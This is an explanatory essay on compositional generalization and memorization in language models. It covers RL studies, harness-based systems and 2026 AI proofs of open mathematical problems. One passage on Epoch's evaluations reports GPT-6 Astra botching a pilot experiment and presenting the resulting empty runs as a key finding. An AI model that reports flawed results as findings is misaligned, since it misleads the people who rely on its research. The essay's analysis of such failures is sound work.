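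Researchers trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models then solved 68 to 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 percent of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. To test new structures, the researchers removed A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number one. It could write them before training, but almost never did for the puzzles that needed them. Training therefore taught it when to use these patterns, even though none of them was the intended solution to any training puzzle.

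Some patterns stayed harder than others. With 8, 3, 8 and 3, the way to reach 24 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before it has written the divisor, which equals one third. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. The table shows how often the model was correct when it used each four-number pattern whose last operation is a division.

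| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ÷ one | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Two ÷ two | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| One ÷ three | 61 | 76 | 80 |

Putting the complicated part last instead of first lowered the smallest model's score by 16 points, but the largest model's by only 3. For subtraction, the largest model did slightly better with the complicated part last. These results only weakly support Park and colleagues' claim that the bottleneck is fundamental. A more robust finding is that evenly divided problems are easiest for models of every size, which is consistent with those problems' smaller depth.

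### Chained mathematics problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to real mathematics problems in *Composition-RL*. They started from the difficulty that a model learns nothing from a problem when it gets every attempt right, because all the rewards are equal and the weights in the formula above are zero. For a model with 4 billion parameters, about three quarters of the training problems soon reached that state.

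Chaining easy problems together made them useful for training again. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The chained version calls that sum X, replaces a 1 in a second problem with Y, and adds that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to get the number it needs for the second, and it gets a reward only for the final answer.

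After training on chains of two, the models did much better on chains of three. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Model size | Ordinary training problems | With chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Two control experiments with the smallest model suggest that the link between the problems matters. Its average on six standard benchmarks was 28.1 percent after ordinary training and 30.3 percent after training on the same number of chained problems. The average was 24.8 percent when the researchers placed the two problems side by side without linking them, and 28.0 percent when the prompt included the first answer.

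The scores on chains of three are weaker evidence of a new ability to combine skills. If the three parts are independent, a score of 40.3 percent corresponds to solving each part 74 percent of the time, and 69.4 percent to solving each part 89 percent of the time. Some of that improvement could come from better mathematics or from familiarity with an odd format in which a letter in one problem stands for the answer to the previous one. A chain of three is also only one link longer than the chains in training.

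### Where the transfer stops

Reinforcement learning on single skills doesn't by itself teach models to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on single operations with training on sequences of operations. A single operation might insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3]. A sequence might insert the 4, delete the first item and then insert a 5, so the model has to keep track of the list as it changes. Training on single operations improved performance on those but helped little or not at all with sequences, while training on sequences helped with both.

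The difference was greatest on calculations that split into branches and later merge. All versions of the model were nearly perfect on the single steps of such a task, but the accuracy of the one trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task. Even the model trained on whole tasks got much worse as the tasks grew larger than those in its training.

He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the chance of failing a combined task:

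P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on the single-step problems used in training, and C measures how badly those problems cover the combined task. Each situation that can arise has a ratio, which is how many times it comes up on average over the whole task divided by its share of the training data. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the task has 20 steps and ε is 1 percent. If the training data match the task perfectly, C is 20 and the bound is 20 percent, close to the 18 percent that the compounding formula gives. If one situation is ten times rarer in training than in the task, C is 200 and the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Low error on single steps therefore doesn't guarantee success when combining them creates unfamiliar situations, though the model may still succeed.

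This agrees with the string experiment, where practice on single functions also failed to carry over to combinations of them. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that models that mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can get a model to start combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them it gave no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills. A possible reason is that attempts also get zero weight when the whole group fails. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, some of which their model could already solve, while reinforcement learning in *Select and Improve* started with problems of three or more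 parts. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that a handful of fine-tuning examples that no shortcut could solve was enough to teach composition in their programming tasks, and that reinforcement learning added no further depth. This conflicts with the results on strings, and it is unclear whether the difference between the tasks explains the conflict.

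### Stable facts that models fail to join

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in finished models. They asked questions about the dates of historical events, such as which of several came first. They counted a question only if the model had given every fact in it consistently across several wordings and had answered each part correctly by itself, so any remaining error should come from combining the facts.

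Three models knew the individual facts about equally well, with 88 to 90 percent stable. When asked which of two events more than 50 years apart came first, Qwen3-8B failed on 0 percent of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12 percent, and DeepHermes-3 on 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Those percentages come from 17, 25 and 19 questions. The difference between 0 and 12 percent could easily be chance, but the difference between 0 and 47 percent is too large to be. Yu and colleagues suspect that the training method explains the gap, because they class Qwen3-8B as trained by reinforcement learning and DeepHermes as trained to imitate written reasoning. But according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-8B, learned to reason from larger Qwen3 models, so the gap is poor evidence for reinforcement learning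 over imitation. The models also have different designs and training data. Yu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on Qwen2.5 alone. With the same questions about two and four facts, reinforcement learning cut the failure rate on four facts from 69.8 to 24.5 percent. Fine-tuning on the answers lowered it only to 63.8 percent, and fine-tuning on worked reasoning raised it to 76.9 percent.

Training helped mostly on questions of the sizes in the training data. The table gives failure rates by number of facts (questions with 7, 9 and 11 facts are counted under 4, 6 and 8 respectively). The last two rows show results with a larger training budget.

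| Reinforcement learning on | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| 2 and 4 facts | 24.5 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| 2, 4 and 6 facts | 8.5 | 27.9 | 71.9 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 facts | 7.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 |

This looks like a distribution gap that closes one size at a time, but much of the collapse came from limiting the models to four sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3 reason at length, it corrected 23 of 32 failures, and its failure rate no longer rose with the number of facts. Of the errors the researchers reviewed, 28 percent were problems of format or scoring rather than real failures. The questions also test long chains of dependent steps less than the term "depth" suggests, because depth here counts facts, which a model can look up in any order.

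### Letting a program do the combining

Developers can also change a model's input without changing its abilities. A harness is the program around a model that decides what text each request contains. Most harnesses include the model's whole history in every request, so a long task produces a prompt unlike anything in training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that a better harness can turn an unfamiliar task into requests that are each familiar, which they call "locally in-distribution".

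Their main example is the Recursive Language Model. The long text stays outside the model's prompt, and the model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends them to fresh copies of the model, and combines the replies. If the task is to count certain kinds of question in a long list, each copy has to label only a few of them, however long the list is. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, this system did well on versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without a harness improved much less on them. The system also applied a strategy it had learned to new subject matter, for instance going from finding documents in a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

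Transfer was weaker when the new tasks needed a different strategy. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of a harness built on Qwen3.8-27B only from 46.1 to 48.5 percent. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 study a separate portion of each benchmark, devise a program for it, and create practice tasks with different content that the same program would solve. Fine-tuning on solutions to those tasks raised the average to 58.5 percent. The fine-tuned model had not seen the test material, but Claude had devised the strategies for those benchmarks, so the result is closer to widening the range of strategies covered in training than to the model discovering new ones itself.

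A last experiment tested whether the trained system could combine whole solutions. It had to solve four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next. It solved these tasks 97.5 percent of the time when they were separate, so it would have solved all four about 90 percent of the time if combining them added no difficulty, but it did so only 55.2 percent of the time. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system lowered this to 47.2 percent, and training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5 percent. The same examples lowered the success rate of the original Qwen3.8-27B, which had learned the separate tasks less well, from 19.3 to 9.9 percent.

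The program therefore supplies only part of the composition. It keeps the pieces apart and combines the results without error, but the model writes the program and has to learn when to use it. This division doesn't matter to a developer who wants long tasks done, but it matters to the memorization argument. Success with a harness shows that a model can state a method for combining steps, but not that the network could carry it out unaided.

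### What would count as abstraction

A developer can nearly always raise a model's score on a combination of skills by training on it, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the model has learned a general rule or has only been trained on more cases. Chang and colleagues count a new question as covered if a chain of swaps leads to it from the training examples. To show that it has learned a general rule, a model has to answer questions that no such chain reaches.

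The held-out functions come closest to this. None of them had appeared inside another function in the researchers' training data, so the model had nothing in those examples to swap and must have carried over the rule for nesting. Some doubt remains because that rule is common in the code in Llama's pre-training data. Testing a new way of combining skills, one that no existing text uses, would remove that doubt.

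If a model has learned a general rule, its accuracy should fall with the number of steps about as fast as its accuracy per step predicts, with no sudden drop just past the training sizes. After reinforcement learning on problems with up to six facts, Qwen2.5 solved 72 percent of six-fact problems. That is about 95 percent per fact, which predicts 65 percent at eight facts. It scored 28 percent, and reached 64 only when the training included eight facts, as expected if training only widened the range of sizes it could handle. The string model also fell short, since its 64 percent on two functions predicts 51 percent on three and it scored 27. Its errors fit a general rule better, though, because it usually followed the nesting and went wrong inside a single function. Some functions also lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder and may explain part of the shortfall.

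A convincing experiment would start with a model whose entire training text is known. Researchers would teach it many skills, show it an invented way of combining only a few of them, and then test whether it can combine the others in new arrangements and at several times the depth. If the model had learned the rule, a few examples should be enough, and more skills shouldn't require more examples of combining them.

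## What the failures imply about the models' best results

Even without such an experiment, some people have drawn broad conclusions from the failures about a model's peaks, the tasks or fields in which it scores far above its general level. They argue that if GPT-4 had only a habit of adding in base 10, its good exam results probably came from habits too, and that a collection of habits isn't general intelligence.

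That reasoning assumes that a model's failure on one task shows why it succeeds on another, and that a system with narrow abilities can't be generally intelligent.

### Who draws the conclusion and who rejects it

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) states the conclusion in a strong form. It compares language models to the brain in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, which never touches the real world and experiences only illusions that a computer feeds it. The paper argues that because the models have only text to learn from, their output is "confined within the training data".

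Ma and colleagues suggest, partly from exam results, that GPT-4's high scores may come from memorizing by repetition. GPT-4 did better in subjects where cramming works, such as history, geography and biology, than in mathematics, physics and chemistry. On questions from China's college entrance exam, it scored 78.2 percent in history, where people average 64, but 16.1 percent on fill-in mathematics questions, where people average 73.

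Even then, the pattern had exceptions. In the same set of results, GPT-4 scored 89.6 percent on SAT mathematics and 84.5 percent on the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People average 66 and 56 percent on them. The pattern has since reversed, and mathematics is now one of AI's strongest fields.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a better version of this doubt in April 2025. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes his remark that models had memorized practically every known fact but had not made "a single new discovery". His version is better because it can be proved wrong. If models only recite, they should never discover anything, however much they know.

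The experimenters have mostly been more careful. Wu and colleagues attribute the scores of the models they tested "at least in part" to behavior that works only under default conditions, but also credit them with some abstract skill. Shojaee and colleagues go further, suggesting there may be fundamental barriers to general reasoning. By contrast, Webb, Holyoak and Lu still argue that an ability to reason by analogy emerged in these models.

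Others reject the conclusion because the failures went away. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalled that mathematics used to be strangely hard for language models and added, "People used to gloat about that" (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). djbinder (2026) draws the same contrast between past and present in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, citing the multiplication study by Dziri and colleagues as an example of the failures people once mocked.

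This is a good reply to anyone who said that language models would never be able to multiply, but a weaker one to Wu and colleagues, whose claim was about particular models. GPT-4's scores in 2023 could have come from narrow procedures even if its successors have better ones.

Failures on altered tasks are also limited as evidence about a model's best results, because the drop in accuracy on one task predicts little about the drop on another. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 lost little accuracy when the word order of English changed but nearly all of it under some of the changed compass directions. If the drops vary that much within one model, a failure in base 9 is decent evidence about how the model adds in base 10 but hardly any evidence about how it passed a law exam, so each of the best results needs its own test.

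### People under unfamiliar rules

A gap under changed rules isn't enough to rule out general intelligence, because people show one too. Most of us would add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes. We would still say we can add, because with paper and enough time we could find and correct the mistakes. Linguists would call these errors of performance rather than competence.

Mental rotation is a well-studied example. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shepard and Metzler (1971), in which people judged whether two pictures showed the same object. People took longer the further one picture was turned from the other, but they seldom answered wrongly. GPT-4 had to draw objects upside down instead of recognizing them, and its accuracy fell considerably.

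Extra time doesn't always help people, though. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4, even without a time limit.

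Most people solve the Wason selection task when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. They check the beer drinker's age and the young person's drink, and ignore the adult and the person with a soda. The logic seems to be the same as in the abstract version, which most people fail, and only the familiarity seems to differ. By the reasoning applied to GPT-4, people therefore have a narrow procedure for familiar rules and no general grasp of "if". Psychologists dispute that interpretation because catching rule-breakers may be a different task from testing whether a statement is true, and critics object to the tests on models for much the same reason.

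Other comparisons favor people, who handled scrambled alphabets better than GPT-4 and score far above GPT-3's zero on reversed facts. The most useful comparison for this dispute would test people on all eleven of Wu and colleagues' tasks, with and without a time limit, but nobody appears to have done this.

Letting a model write out its reasoning is the closest equivalent to giving a person extra time. This helped GPT-5 recall facts in reverse but didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet with edited brain teasers. In base-9 arithmetic, GPT-4 gained far more from worked examples than from writing out steps.

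A gap in performance between default and counterfactual tasks can't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. A very large gap that persists even with unlimited time, clear instructions and a few examples would be much better evidence, but few experiments on models have shown that such a gap persists with all three.

### Theorems that nobody had written down

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. djbinder calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the preceding six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

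Verbatim recall can't produce the first proof of a theorem, because there is no earlier proof to recall. An old paper might contain an unnoticed solution to an obscure problem, but nobody overlooked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The largest batch of results came from OpenAI on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released papers on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. The typical result took about three hours of the computing available to ordinary ChatGPT Pro users. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases. For 42 percent, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so text that only sounds like a proof would fail.

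A model could still have memorized the methods, and there is good evidence that it learned and reused them. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite technique replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object from ergodic theory, which studies long-run behavior. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this technique, and two recent papers that build on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative.

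Describing this as recombining what others had written wouldn't distinguish it from most human mathematics. Sauer notes that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. The hard part is seeing that a trick fits a problem nobody has tried it on. A procedure tuned to familiar cases wouldn't find such a fit, at least if "familiar" means roughly the way base 10 is familiar and base 9 isn't.

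The results differ in how far they go beyond recombination. Before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form that ruled out unwanted zeros in a quarter of the region where they could have been. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's paper introduces a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

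The same release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, and had hoped to extend that result by defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula. Nobody managed it, and the model's proof avoids that step, so it's hard to see the proof as repeating the usual approach. Scott Aaronson writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 results (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

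In principle, researchers could use Chang and colleagues' definition of pattern matching to determine more exactly how far these proofs go beyond the training text. But they would need that text, which OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published.

It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the model. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is evidence about a person and a model working together. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results. *Q* points out that even a generic prompt can hide human expertise in choosing the problems, training the model and verifying the solutions. Verbatim recall still doesn't explain the results, since the people involved didn't have the proofs either.

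### Why checkable answers matter

Mathematics suits language models unusually well, for reasons unrelated to recitation. In reinforcement learning, a program can score mathematical answers automatically, so developers can give a model enormous amounts of practice with reliable feedback. They can't easily do this for choosing a research topic, because success is hard to define and may take years to show.

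A checker also helps after training. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q, the success rate per attempt, is 1 percent, 500 attempts give a 99.3 percent chance of at least one correct answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out that answer. If the attempts are research plans and nobody can tell which one is good, a user who picks at random still has a 1 percent chance. This example is illustrative and doesn't describe how OpenAI ran its model, but a system could do very well in one field and poorly in another with the same success rate per attempt.

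The models' best results in mathematics therefore still have two possible explanations. The models may have a general ability that shows up first where feedback is plentiful, or training may have built an ability that works only on problems like those it could score. Proofs alone can't show which is right, because every proof can be checked.

Checkability isn't the whole explanation either. *Q* compared rates of discovery up to August 2026, before the big mathematical releases. Reports of software flaws had risen sharply. For curl, a widely used data-transfer program, they went from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. But seven records of progress in optimization showed no clear acceleration, even though a computer can measure results such as the time needed to train a small language model and the playing strength of the chess engine Stockfish. People may have spent less on AI for these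 problems, companies may have kept their improvements secret, or the problems may suit language models less well.

### Work without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They still call the technology transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and they don't conclude that it only memorizes.

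The research group Epoch AI has the most detailed results, because it tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. However, it had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

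In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would have asked whether the setup was at fault. But Astra wasn't reciting a memorized answer, because the data were new and nobody had written down that false conclusion for it to repeat.

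In November, none of the six models tested, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

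METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, got similar results. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen's early answer is that it cannot.

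Reusing existing ideas may be memorization, but OpenAI's model also reused one, Sauer's technique, and a mathematician called the outcome creative. The difference is whether the borrowed idea fits the problem. When an idea fits badly, the proof fails and the model can try again, but a research plan gives no such signal. A model that stops at its first attempt will then submit its first idea, which is likely to be something common in its training text. If this conjecture is right, the models' weakness lies at least as much in judging and revising ideas as in producing them. It would be easy to test by giving the models reliable criticism partway through the same tasks.

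These studies weren't designed to detect memorization, and none compares a familiar version of an open-ended task with an equally hard unfamiliar one, as the base-9 test does for addition. The graders also worked for the organizations whose tasks they were grading, and the models had only examples to show them some of what the graders wanted, such as Epoch's graphic style. The results are good evidence that the models' abilities are uneven, but they provide little evidence about why.

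### Which versions of the conclusion survive

The models' best results are not recited text. Recitation was already a doubtful explanation in 2023, when GPT-4 added most pairs of four-digit numbers correctly, and it can't explain proofs of open problems.

For particular models and tasks, the evidence supports the more limited claim that some high scores depend on procedures that work only under familiar conditions. The base-9 results support it for GPT-4's addition. Extending the claim to another of the models' best results would require a matched test of that result, and nobody has devised a good one for research mathematics. It isn't obvious how to alter an open problem the way switching to base 9 alters addition.

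The best-supported claim is the modest one by Wu and colleagues that success on benchmarks isn't sufficient evidence of a fully general capacity. Epoch's November results are a recent example. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable scored 17 points higher. Anyone who had seen only the benchmark scores would have expected the two models to be equally useful.

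Whether the models have general intelligence depends heavily on the definition. Ethan Mollick, who studies and writes about the use of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, or a "jagged" form of it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Ma and colleagues instead require an agent that can take on unlimited tasks, set itself new ones, act on its own values and model the real world. A system could prove any number of theorems without meeting those conditions.

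If "general" means able to do nearly all kinds of intellectual work as well as a competent person, language models are still not general in late 2026. But the evidence for this comes from rejected papers and failed office tasks, which would count just as much against the models if they had memorized nothing.
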